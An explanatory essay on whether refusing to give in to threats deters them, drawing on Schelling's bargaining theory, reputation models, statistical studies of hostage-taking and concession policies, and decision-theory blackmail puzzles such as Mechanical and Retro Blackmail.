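# Refusing to give in to threats: "don't negotiate with terrorists" as a policy

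## Why would refusing to give in to threats prevent them?

"Don't negotiate with terrorists" is the maxim that a government, or anyone else who faces threats, should never reward them, because people who expect no reward have less reason to make threats. American and British politicians have repeated it for decades. Briggs (2022), in *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’*, traces it to March 1973, when Palestinian militants held hostages in the Saudi embassy in Khartoum. President Richard Nixon told a press conference, seemingly off the cuff, that there could be no negotiation, and the Western hostages died the next day. Ronald Reagan later promised "no negotiation with terrorists of any kind". *A Prisoner’s Dilemma*, in the HKS Student Policy Review, describes his position as short-lived.

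The reasoning behind the maxim is older than these statements. Economists worked it out in the study of bargaining, and it applies equally to hostage-takers, blackmailers, protection rackets and countries that threaten punitive tariffs. Refusing to give in may change how many threats people make in future, and it changes what happens to whoever is under threat now. These two effects often conflict. The maxim is a claim about the first, but the hostages in Khartoum were already under threat and faced the second.

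Governments do talk to terrorists, although the maxim, taken literally, forbids it. President Clinton met Gerry Adams, the leader of the IRA's political wing, in 1995, while the IRA was on the State Department's terror list. Briggs notes that some governments use a narrower formula, under which they make no "substantial concessions". MacIntosh (2016), in *Should Terrorists Negotiate With Us?*, also takes the maxim to be about conceding. A concession is anything of value that the target gives in answer to a demand, such as a ransom, a prisoner release or a change of policy. A kidnapper gains nothing from talks that produce no concession, unless the talks themselves bring something the kidnapper wants, such as recognition.

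MacIntosh rejects the maxim even in this form, arguing that many terrorists have a just grievance and that a government that will concede nothing gives them no reason to stop. MacIntosh responds to the worry that concessions encourage more violence by saying that governments should negotiate faster. That is a fair answer if a group has one limited demand and will stop once it is met, but a poor one if the group can always make another demand, or if onlookers with no grievance notice that violence gets quick results.

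### Threats, offers and warnings

A target who refuses threats has to be able to recognise one. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, defines a threat as a declaration that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do if the moment came. A householder who tells a trespasser he will shoot is making a threat, but if he says he will call the police, he is giving what Schelling calls a "warning", since he would want to call them anyway.

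The difference between a threat and a warning matters because refusing to give in does not deter warnings. A lender who tells a borrower to pay or lose the house sounds coercive, but the lender would repossess anyway, since the house is worth more to the lender than an unpaid debt. A borrower who refuses to pay on principle loses the house without discouraging lenders from repossessing others.

Offers are hard to separate from threats. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (Nesov, 2010) starts from the ordinary idea of a default, meaning what would have happened had the other party done nothing special. A blackmailer leaves the target with two options that are both worse than the default, while a trader leaves the target with options that are better. But once a demand has arrived, the default is no longer available, so the target has to compare real options with something that did not happen.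 If the chosen default is bad enough, any threat can be described as an offer, as in Nesov's example of "a charitable gift of not blowing up your car".

Readers of the post tried to define the baseline, with mixed success. One proposed asking what the other party would have done if he had not thought that the target responds to incentives. Suppose a passer-by asks for $1,000 to pull a child out of a pond. The demand is blackmail if he would otherwise have rescued the child for nothing, and a trade if he would otherwise have walked on. The same reader saw that a would-be blackmailer could then gain by becoming the sort of person who walks on, because his threats would pass for offers. A firefighters' strike is also hard to classify, since the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering people.

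Another reader suggested looking at what payment encourages. Profiting from blackmail leads people to put more effort into digging up secrets, while profiting from trade leads them to put more into stocking goods that others want. This test doesn't settle the case of the strike, but it seems the most useful one here because the argument for refusal rests entirely on how it changes what others do.

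### When a threat is worth making

The deterrence argument fits in one line of algebra. Suppose that making a threat costs the threatener *k*, in planning and risk of arrest for example. If the target pays, the threatener receives *d*. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, at a cost of *c*. Let *p* be the probability, in the threatener's estimate, that the target will pay. Assume for now that the threatener always carries out a refused threat. The threat is then worth making when

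*pd* − (1 − *p*)*c* − *k* > 0,

which, as long as *d* + *c* is positive, is the same as

*p* > (*k* + *c*) / (*d* + *c*).

With *k* = 1, *d* = 10 and *c* = 5, the right-hand side is 6/15, so the threat is profitable only if the chance of payment is above 0.4. The table keeps *k* and *d* fixed and varies the cost of carrying out the threat.

| Cost of carrying out the threat (*c*) | The threat pays when *p* is | Does certain refusal deter it? |
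| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | above 0.7 | Yes |
| 5 | above 0.4 | Yes |
| 0 | above 0.1 | Yes |
| −8 (a gain of 8) | anything at all | No |

The last row shows the important exception, where the threatener gains 8 from carrying out the threat. He nets 7 from a target who never pays and 9 from one who always does, so refusal reduces his gain by 2 but doesn't deter him. Kidnappers who want publicity may be in this position. By Schelling's definition, such a party is issuing a warning rather than a threat, even if it makes a demand.

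The row with *c* = 0 also applies to a bluffer who loses nothing by walking away when the target refuses. Bluffs are worth trying even when the chance of success is quite low, so a target who wants to discourage them must refuse very consistently.

Because there is a threshold, a half-hearted policy can be worse than none. In the main example, a government that used to pay nine times in ten and now pays five times in ten has deterred nobody, because *p* is still above 0.4. Just as many people are taken hostage, and the government refuses to pay for more of them. Real threateners differ in their costs and hopes, so threats would decline more gradually than this as *p* falls, but there is no reason to expect the decline to be proportional.

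### Why a bare promise to refuse is doubtful

The probability *p* is the threatener's estimate, and announcing a policy of refusal may not change it much. Suppose the target would lose 10 by paying and 50 if the threat were carried out. Before any threat, the target has good reason to say it will refuse. Once the threat has arrived, the target loses 40 more by refusing than by paying. A threatener who can work this out will expect payment whatever the target has announced.

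Refusal can still be the better policy over many threats. A target who receives ten threats a year and always pays loses 100. A target who always refuses loses 50 per threat, so with these numbers refusal is better only if it prevents more than four in five threats, leaving fewer than two a year. The harm from the policy falls on hostages already held, while the benefit goes to people who never learn that they were at risk.

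The threatener has the same difficulty. Schelling (1956) points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that once a threat has failed, the threatener has no incentive to carry it out. He would lose *c* and gain nothing. The model above assumed that he would carry it out anyway. In practice, each side is trying to convince the other that it will act against its own interest, and the outcome depends a good deal on which side succeeds first.

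### Precommitment

Schelling's remedy is to give up the ability to choose. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. His freedom to pay more is only, in Schelling's phrase, "freedom to capitulate", so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

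A target can do the same. If the target in the earlier example would forfeit 60 by paying, it would lose 70 in total by paying and 50 by suffering the harm. The target now prefers to refuse when the moment comes, so the threatener, who would lose *k* + *c* = 6, should leave the target alone. Everyday versions are common. A robber gains nothing by frightening someone who cannot open the door, so banks fit vaults with time locks, and some trucks carry signs explaining that the driver does not control the alarm and lock system.

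Being unreachable can also prevent threats, because a threat has to reach its target to work. Schelling observes that a kidnapper cannot expect a ransom if he cannot contact the victim's friends or relatives, and suggests a "perhaps impractical" law that would confine all of them as soon as a kidnapping occurs. In this case, refusing to talk protects the target by keeping the threat from being received, which is a different mechanism from refusing to pay.

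Timing is the main limitation. The target must be bound, and visibly so, before the threatener is. Disbelief or absence is useless when the messenger arrives with a threat to which the sender is already committed, and if both sides have bound themselves, both suffer the harm. (Whether a target that never bound itself can still have reason to refuse is a separate dispute in decision theory.)

The other limitation is that many commitments can be undone. In the house example, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. This problem is especially serious for governments, because the body that makes a binding rule can usually repeal it. Schelling gives a stronger example, in which an executive negotiates under a law and everyone knows that Congress will not reconvene in time to change it.

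### Reputation

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, groups the ways of making a commitment credible into three kinds: reducing one's freedom of action, manipulating future payoffs and manipulating risk. Reputation is a way of manipulating future payoffs. A target who expects many threats can accept the harm from refusing one in order to discourage others, because conceding would invite more demands. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has later accidents to consider.

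This sounds like common sense, but game theorists found it surprisingly hard to justify. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1978) imagines a chain store with branches in 20 towns and one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, and everyone sees what has happened so far. In the version in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel 1986), if a competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the competitor earns 1. If the competitor enters, each earns 2 if the chain accommodates it and 0 if the chain fights. Here the entrant is the threatener, accommodation is a concession and fighting is a costly refusal.

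Fighting early looks sensible. If the chain fights the first seven entrants and that scares off the next nine, it has earned 45 with four towns still to go, compared with 40 for accommodating all twenty.

In the last town, though, no later competitor is watching, so the chain has no reputation to protect and will accommodate. Everyone knows this, so nothing the chain does in the nineteenth town can affect the twentieth, and it will accommodate in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so the chain accommodates and the competitor enters in every town. Selten accepted the logic but doubted that well-informed people would behave this way, so he called it a paradox.

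Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the chain-store paradox by adding a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs. If competitors think there is a slight chance that the chain profits from fighting, an ordinary chain can fight early entrants to appear to be one that does. Each fight makes competitors think this is more likely, and most of them stay out. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, likewise found that fighting early entrants can be rational even when each fight, taken alone, loses money. Trockel explains that the effect fades near the end, when too few towns remain for the reputation to be worth the money lost in fighting.

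A reputation for refusing can protect a target that faces a long run of threats, provided that threateners are not quite sure what it would do and can see how it responded to earlier threats. Schelling makes publicity a condition of pledging one's reputation. A government that can pay secretly can give in while appearing to have refused, and threateners who suspect this will discount its record.

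### What it takes to deter hostage-taking

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used this kind of analysis to ask when a government facing hostage-takers would want to bind itself not to negotiate. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe the order of moves. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely an attempt to take hostages is to fail at the outset. The terrorists then weigh their chances of capturing someone and of winning concessions, and attack if their expected payoff is positive. If they capture hostages, the government concedes or refuses.

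The government does not know in advance how damaging a refusal will be, because that depends on who the hostages are. A pledge that holds for most captives may fail for an especially important one. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because the government sincerely prefers it beforehand but abandons it when the time comes. Sandler and Arce give two examples. Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren seized at Maalot in May 1974, and the Reagan administration traded arms for three hostages in 1985 and 1986. A threatener who understands this has a reason to look for captives the government could least bear to lose.

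According to Sandler and Arce, the analysis makes the success of a no-negotiation policy depend on four conditions, all of them doubtful in practice:

- The government's pledge is credible, which may take something as drastic as a constitutional amendment or a costly punishment for breaking it.
- Information is complete, so no captive turns out to be unexpectedly costly to abandon.
- The terrorists gain only from concessions.
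- The government spends enough on protection to prevent successful captures.

The condition on protection looks stronger than necessary. If the other three held in full, nobody would go to the trouble of taking a hostage who was certain to bring nothing, guarded or not. Protection helps when the pledge is not fully credible. In the earlier example (*k* = 1, *d* = 10, *c* = 5), if the threatener loses only *k* in a failed attempt, guards who stop half of all attempts raise the threshold for *p* from 0.4 to about 0.47. If guards stop nine attempts in ten, the threatener would only break even against a government that always pays.

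Refusing to give in prevents attacks only if terrorists have too little to gain without concessions, and a pledge can't ensure that. Sandler and Arce note that a fanatical group may fully believe a government's promise to refuse and still attack, because even a failed mission advertises the cause or brings martyrdom.

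## Do governments that refuse concessions suffer fewer kidnappings?

The United States has officially refused concessions to hostage-takers for more than fifty years, but it is hard to tell from the history of American hostages whether refusal deters kidnappers. This is partly because the policy began almost by accident and has never covered everyone who might pay a ransom.

When guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador to Brazil in September 1969, the US government held Brazil responsible for getting him back, and Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange. Guatemala, Haiti, Mexico and the Dominican Republic later made similar trades for American diplomats, with tacit US approval. Jenkins (2018) argues in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* that the policy's original aim was to stop host governments from leaving such problems to the United States. Deterrence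 later became the main justification.

In Khartoum in 1973, the hostage-takers' demands included the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had assassinated Senator Robert Kennedy. The US sent a senior diplomat to talk, but Nixon could hardly have freed Sirhan. Nixon's answer to a question about that one demand became general policy without any review of the alternatives.

### Whom the policy binds

The US policy against concessions binds only the US government. Officials advise families and companies against paying ransoms but do not stop them, and other governments may make concessions on behalf of American captives. In 1985 hijackers took an American airliner to Lebanon and demanded that Israel release more than 700 prisoners. Israel freed some during the talks, calling the timing a coincidence, and 700 more after the last hostages were free. The United States had promised only that it would not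 retaliate against Lebanon.

The US also exchanges prisoners in wartime. In 2014 it gave up five Taliban leaders for a captured soldier, Bowe Bergdahl. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) defends the exchange as ordinary diplomacy between warring parties, but a kidnapper might not distinguish it from paying ransom.

The Reagan administration broke the policy when it secretly sold arms to Iran, expecting Iran to get its Lebanese allies to free American hostages. The captors released Americans one at a time while kidnapping others, which gave them what Jenkins calls a "bank account" of hostages to trade.

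### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The strongest statistical evidence for the policy comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared the US and UK with the rest of the European Union and with ten "Concessionaires", countries whose governments reportedly pay: Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Most of the Concessionaires are also in the EU, so the groups overlap. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which kidnappers obtained a concession:

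| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| EU without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions slightly more often for Americans than for citizens of the Concessionaires, despite Washington's official policy of refusing them. Jenkins suggests that the American figure reflects the Iranian arms deals and concessions by other governments. After 2001, kidnappers won concessions in about one in ten American cases and one in four Concessionaire cases, still a much smaller difference than the declared policies would suggest.

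Brandt and colleagues used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model to estimate how kidnapping responds when kidnappers obtain a concession in negotiations. Kidnappings are rare enough that monthly counts vary a lot by chance. A group of countries that averages two a month will have some months with none and a few with five. The Poisson part of the model describes this variation around an average rate. The changepoint part estimates when the rate itself shifted, as it might when a war starts. Because the model is Bayesian, it gives a range of likely values with probabilities attached instead of a single best guess.

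Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) found that terrorists' success in winning concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013. Sandler summarised the result as "trading one for one", meaning that each hostage freed by a concession leads to roughly one new capture.

The 87% is the increase in kidnappings that Brandt and colleagues think the US and UK avoided by mostly refusing concessions. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), a press release from their university, wrongly presents it as a gap between countries that pay and countries that don't. Raw counts of hostages show no such gap.

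Brandt and colleagues estimate that concessions raised the kidnapping rate by 80% for the EU after 2006 and by 72% for the Concessionaires after 2008. But concessions and kidnappings could also rise together without either causing the other, because a group that gains territory can capture more foreigners and hold out for better terms. The changepoints should account for some of this, though perhaps not all. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda's kidnappers took some of their victims in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier targets than Americans or Britons.

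### Are citizens of refusing countries safer?

If kidnappers look for victims whose governments pay, citizens of those countries should be over-represented among hostages. Loertscher and Milton (2015), in *Held Hostage*, looked for this pattern in a database of 1,485 Westerners kidnapped abroad between 2001 and mid-2015. Jihadist groups kidnapped about eight Westerners a year up to 2009 and 17 a year from 2010 to 2014, but the increase was broadly similar across the six countries with the most victims. There was no discernible increase specific to France, which the press often accuses of paying. Loertscher and Milton concluded that nationality does not appear to influence who gets kidnapped.

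New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) reached a similar conclusion from data on 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. The US had the most hostages, with 225, followed by Italy with 148, France with 143 and Britain with 137. Britain and France make the most useful comparison because they have similar populations but opposite policies. Kidnappers took almost the same number of people from each.

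However, if kidnappers took equal numbers of French and British citizens, but twice as many French citizens worked where kidnappers operate, each French citizen would have run about half the risk. Loertscher and Milton say that figures on how many foreigners of each nationality were present are largely unavailable, and without them the ranking means little. For example, kidnappers took French citizens about three times as often as Americans, relative to each country's total population. Deterrence could explain the difference, but it could equally be that a larger share of French people live or work in dangerous places.

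The numbers are also small. Jenkins finds 356 kidnappings of Americans in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2016, an average of eight a year, with no visible drop after Nixon's announcement. A single incident can change a country's rank. Rebels in Niger seized 22 Italians in 2006, for example, and Islamic State took 77 Turks in 2014. Counts of Americans kidnapped since 2001 range from 84 (Horner) to 168 (Loertscher and Milton) and 225 (New America), because they cover different years and kinds of captor.

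### What happens to the hostages

A hostage's nationality matters much more after capture. Loertscher and Milton give the example of two aid workers, Federico Motka and David Haines, whom militants kidnapped together in Syria in 2013 and held in the same prison. Motka, an Italian, went free in May 2014, and Islamic State beheaded Haines, who was British, four months later.

Jihadist groups executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. They released 81% of Italian hostages, 69% of French, 24% of British and 16% of American. New America reports that 43% of American hostages died, remained captive or were unaccounted for, compared with 19% of all Western hostages. Excluding cases with unknown outcomes, captors had killed or were still holding 28% of American hostages and 12% of all Western hostages.

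Policy cannot explain the whole difference. Jihadists had other reasons to kill Americans and Britons, whose governments were fighting them in Iraq and Afghanistan. Jenkins notes that jihadist captors murdered 32% of their British hostages while other captors murdered 6% of theirs, although the British government refused to pay either. Many of the other captors probably wanted money, which private parties could supply. But Loertscher and Milton observe that jihadists are similarly hostile to France and still release far more of its citizens.

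In 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau, French President Sarkozy resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's data, 12 came after that raid. This suggests that paying fewer ransoms may have led to more deaths, but the rescue attempts also contributed. Germaneau's captors murdered him after the raid, and four other hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for actual or threatened raids. France also continued to pay some ransoms.

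A rough calculation can compare the harm to hostages with the benefit of deterrence. If Brandt and colleagues are right that conceding leads to 87% more kidnappings, then for every 100 people kidnapped under a policy of refusal, 187 would be kidnapped under a policy of concession. If captors killed 12% of the 187, about 22 would die. Refusal would therefore save hostages' lives only if captors killed fewer than about 22% of the 100. Jihadists have killed American hostages at more than twice that rate, and their rate for British hostages is also above 22%.

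This calculation understates the case for refusing concessions in some ways. It leaves out the extra people who would be held for months if governments made concessions, and anyone killed with weapons bought with ransom money. Some of the executions were also due to hostility to the US and UK. Still, the calculation shows that a policy can prevent nearly half of all kidnappings and yet increase the number of hostages who die.

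### Do the findings conflict?

Jenkins, who reviews all three studies, says Brandt and colleagues contradict Loertscher and Milton. Their findings conflict less than they seem to, because Brandt and colleagues estimate what happens over time after a concession, while the other two studies compare nationalities.

If a French ransom led kidnappers in the Sahel to send out more men, who seized whichever foreigners they came across, the danger would rise equally for Britons and the French. Comparing kidnappings of the two nationalities would then not reveal the ransom's effect. Loertscher and Milton allow for this possibility. They also describe an Argentine engineer whose captors in Nigeria in 2015 confused South America with the United States, which suggests that some kidnappers do not choose their victims by passport.

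If kidnapping works this way, a British refusal makes all foreigners slightly safer, while British hostages bear the harm. A government that refused alone would do little to protect its own citizens.

Part of the disagreement remains, because Brandt and colleagues also claim that American and British policy protects Americans and Britons in particular. This requires kidnappers to tell nationalities apart, which some can do, at least after the capture. Jenkins describes criminal gangs that seize anyone they can and sell the captives to terrorist groups. A buyer who wants a ransom would presumably offer less for an American.

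Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it, though he admits he is "on soft ground". The Brazilian government's willingness to trade seems to have invited larger demands. It released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas seized that December. Neighbouring Uruguay refused to release prisoners, and kidnappings continued there too.

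### Why kidnappers may ignore a refusal

A policy of refusal can deter only kidnappers who know about it, believe it and care about it. Ignorance of the policy is probably the least important problem, since Jenkins attributes just 18 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans to remote tribal groups or to individuals, some of them mentally ill, who are unlikely to have understood it.

Governments have difficulty convincing kidnappers that they won't make concessions, because kidnappers often suspect a secret deal, sometimes correctly. Uruguay's Tupamaro guerrillas released the British ambassador in 1971 after eight months without getting any prisoners freed in return, and British officials treated this as a victory for firmness. In 2002 a newspaper reported that the release had followed a secret payment of £42,000.

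Jenkins considers the biggest obstacle to deterrence to be kidnappers' indifference to whether the government makes concessions. Unidentified kidnappers, apparently mostly criminals, carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings, and a criminal who wants cash will take it just as readily from a family or an employer. Terrorists may want publicity, status among rival groups or protection from bombing, all of which they can get without a concession. Others take Americans to make demands on a different government. Some make demands they expect the government to reject, so they can kill the hostage and blame the government.

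When kidnappers hold hostages of several nationalities, a government's refusal to pay may also give them a reason to kill its citizens. Killing them forfeits no ransom and can frighten the governments that might pay for the rest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Kidnapping Ransoms and Sahel* discusses an article that makes this point, with the example of Edwin Dyer, a Briton killed in 2009.

### Diverted kidnappers and destroyed groups

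Even when a government's refusal is credible, kidnappers may target someone else. Argentina's government took a hard line in the early 1970s, so guerrillas turned to companies. In 1971 they made a firm pay for food for the poor in exchange for releasing its executives. By 1972 they were demanding cash, and the sums soon reached millions, then tens of millions, of dollars. Foreign companies withdrew their expatriate staff, but the kidnappers switched to local employees. The government had technically banned private ransoms but rarely interfered.

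The kidnappings in Argentina ended when the military destroyed the guerrilla groups through repression that also crushed peaceful opposition. Brazil and Uruguay did much the same, with mass arrests and torture. By the mid-1970s kidnapping had declined in all three countries, although Brazil had made concessions, Uruguay had refused to, and companies in Argentina had paid ransoms. Jenkins concludes that the fate of the kidnappers mattered more than any policy on concessions.

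Refusal can easily get too much credit when hostage-taking falls. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* notes that hostage-taking declined as governments destroyed the groups responsible and fortified their embassies. Governments were also becoming more resistant to demands at the same time, and the decline strengthened the belief that refusal worked.

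Ordinary crime in the US shows that kidnapping can become rare even where people routinely pay. Kidnapping for ransom was fairly common in the 1920s and 1930s. After the kidnapping and death of Charles Lindbergh's infant son, Congress made it a federal crime to take a victim across state lines. The FBI let families negotiate and used the contacts to trace the kidnappers. It eventually caught nearly all of them, and professional criminals gave up the business. In terms of the earlier model, the police made the threat riskier for kidnappers without changing the chance of payment.

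Force doesn't always have this effect. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attributed to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. Killing some members of a group is evidently different from destroying the group, which a government may be unable to do abroad.

### Recent evidence

Lohse and Nyga (2025), summarised in Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?*, compared attacks in the Sahel by two jihadist groups, JNIM and the Islamic State in the Greater Sahara, between 2017 and 2023. They examined whether JNIM's attacks increased relative to its rival's in the 90 days after it received a ransom. In two instances, the number or intensity of attacks rose. This supports the worry that ransoms finance violence, but two instances are few, and they could not fully account for other sources of money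 and did not measure kidnappings.

JNIM still earns large sums from kidnapping foreigners. ADF Magazine's *JNIM Targets Wealthy Foreigners for Ransoms* (2025) cites news reports that the United Arab Emirates paid more than $20 million for one elderly member of Dubai's ruling family. But ADF Magazine's *Report Shows Evolving Trend in Sahelian Kidnappings* (2026) describes how the region's armed groups have shifted towards kidnapping local civilians. Locals were already the usual victims elsewhere. Welsh (2023), in *Terrorist Hostage-Taking in Civil War*, calculates that 82.3% of hostage-taking attacks in civil wars between 1989 and 2018 involved a country's own civilians. Western no-concessions policies have little bearing on most of these cases.

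Governments facing kidnappings at home do not refuse consistently either. In *Talking bodies*, Welsh (2026) studied hostage-takings by six insurgent groups in the Philippines from 1975 to 2018 and found that the government conceded for high-profile victims. Welsh did not test whether concessions led to more kidnappings, but the pattern fits Sandler and Arce's view that a pledge is weak if it holds only for ordinary captives.

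For Americans, the main threat now comes from governments. The Foley Foundation tracks Americans whom armed groups hold hostage or foreign states detain unjustly, but not those kidnapped by criminals for ransom. Its latest report, *2025 Hostage and Wrongful Detainee Landscape* (Richards, 2025), counts 74 Americans held at some point in 2025, 66 of them by states. The US bargains openly over detentions by states, and prisoner exchanges accounted for 15 of the year's 34 releases.

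Richards counts 54 new wrongful detentions by states between 2004 and 2014 and 142 between 2015 and 2025. Over the same periods, new hostage cases fell from about 10.5 to 7.3 a year, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Richards warns that better tracking and a new legal definition of wrongful detention may explain some of the increase in detentions, so the figures don't establish that threats multiplied where the US was willing to trade and declined where it refused. New cases of both kinds combined fell from 27 in 2024 to 14 in 2025, but the 2025 figure is likely to rise, because the foundation first counted only seven cases for 2024.

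By the end of 2023 the Biden administration had brought home every American wrongfully detained in Venezuela, but between August 2024 and January 2025 Nicolás Maduro's government seized 16 more. The deals that freed the earlier detainees may have encouraged Maduro, but he also had new reasons to want leverage over Washington after the disputed election of July 2024.

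## Is it rational to refuse after the threat has been made?

A reputation for refusing is worth suffering for only if more threats will come. If the target will only ever face one threat, and faces it in private, refusing looks like pure loss. Some decision theorists think refusing can still be rational if the threatener decided to make the threat by predicting what the target would do.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the original example, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a simpler version called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the target $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She can predict the target's response perfectly, and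 she starts the program only if she expects payment. The program then automatically sends the target a letter. Should the target pay after receiving it?

This set-up removes the doubts about credibility that Schelling raised. The blackmailer can't back down, because she can't control the program once it is set. She also bases her decision on what the target would really do, so the target can't bluff.

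### Why the standard theories recommend paying

According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act with the best expected effects. The program is already running, and nothing the target does now can change that. Paying loses $1,000 and refusing loses $1,000,000, so a CDT agent pays.

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that it would be best news to learn one had chosen. Since the target already knows about the letter, news of having paid would mean a loss of $1,000 and news of having refused would mean a loss of $1,000,000, so an EDT agent also pays.

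The blackmailer can work this out, so she threatens both of them. A day earlier, both would have wanted to bind themselves to refuse, because she would then have predicted a refusal and not threatened them. If the letter was otherwise certain to come, they would have paid up to $1,000 to do this. Each theory therefore recommends paying in advance to rule out giving in, even though it recommends giving in once the threat arrives.

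A CDT agent could perhaps make up for this by committing early to refuse, but that fails in Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail case. A researcher copies an AI system's source code and considers releasing a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. After the copying, but before the researcher decides, the system has a chance to modify itself so that it would refuse to pay. The researcher uses the copied code to predict whether it will do so. According to CDT, the modification can't affect a prediction based on a copy made earlier. It can only stop the system from paying if the threat comes. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT system might pay $49 million to avoid the modification.

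### How an agent can refuse without binding itself

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends following whichever policy looked best before any observation, where a policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. In Mechanical Blackmail, a policy of paying brings the letter and a loss of $1,000. A policy of refusing avoids both, so a UDT agent adopts it. If a letter comes anyway, the agent still refuses, without reconsidering the policy.

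Even if it chooses between policies, the system in Retro Blackmail could still treat the researcher's copy as independent of itself. UDT's second component addresses this by having the agent suppose that every copy of its algorithm follows whichever policy it is considering.

Functional decision theory (FDT) builds on the same ideas. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. An FDT agent holding the blackmailer's letter compares two hypothetical worlds:

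- Its procedure responds to the letter by paying. The blackmailer foresees this and sends the letter, and the agent loses $1,000.
- Its procedure responds to the letter by refusing. The blackmailer foresees this and almost certainly sends nothing, so the agent loses almost nothing.

The second world is better, so the agent refuses. Oddly, that world probably contains no letter, although the agent is holding one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They add that an FDT agent would not want to switch to CDT when the letter came, because it would expect agents who would switch to get more letters.

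FDT can look like EDT under another name, since followers of both pay attention to correlations that their acts don't cause. A case called XOR Blackmail separates them. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to her only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. An EDT agent pays, because paying would be proof that the house is sound. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because nothing they do about the letter changes whether the house has termites. As Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, put it, a willingness to pay only changes the conditions under which the letter comes. (Despite the name, this isn't a threat in the usual sense, as the predictor does not offer to harm anyone.)

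### The break-even point

Real threateners make mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, but also has probability *r* of threatening someone who would refuse, after wrongly predicting that they would pay. A policy of paying then costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs *r* × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is better only if *r* is below 0.1%.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, an FDT agent still refuses at a 0.09% error rate, where refusing costs $900 on average. They say the agent would pay at 0.011%, but this appears to be a slip for 0.11%, since refusing costs an average of $1,100 at 0.11% and only $110 at 0.011%.

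More generally, let *d* be the demand, *h* the harm, and *q* the probability that the threatener threatens someone who would pay. Refusal is better when *rh* < *qd*, or

*r*/*q* < *d*/*h*.

Small demands backed by large harms are the hardest to refuse. In Soares and Fallenstein's original example, the demand is $100 million and the harm is $150 million, so refusing is better even if the researcher wrongly threatens 60% of refusers.

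Meeting this condition gave the earlier target, who faced ten threats a year, a reason to adopt a policy of refusing. FDT's distinctive claim is that meeting it is also a reason to refuse the current threat, even if there will never be another.

It follows that FDT is not a rule against ever paying. If the threatener would have made the threat whatever the target's policy, then *r* equals *q*, refusing prevents nothing, and an FDT agent pays whenever the demand is smaller than the harm. (Threateners might make themselves unresponsive on purpose to exploit this, which is a problem of its own.)

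### Is it too late to refuse?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal that rejected it, published a critique, *On Functional Decision Theory*, in 2018. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably but not infallibly, and the target will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks the target should obviously pay. Someone who refuses such threats would probably never have received this one, but the target already has, and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

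Some defenders of FDT answer that a refuser could never be in this position. That is true only if the predictor is perfect, and Schwarz's isn't.

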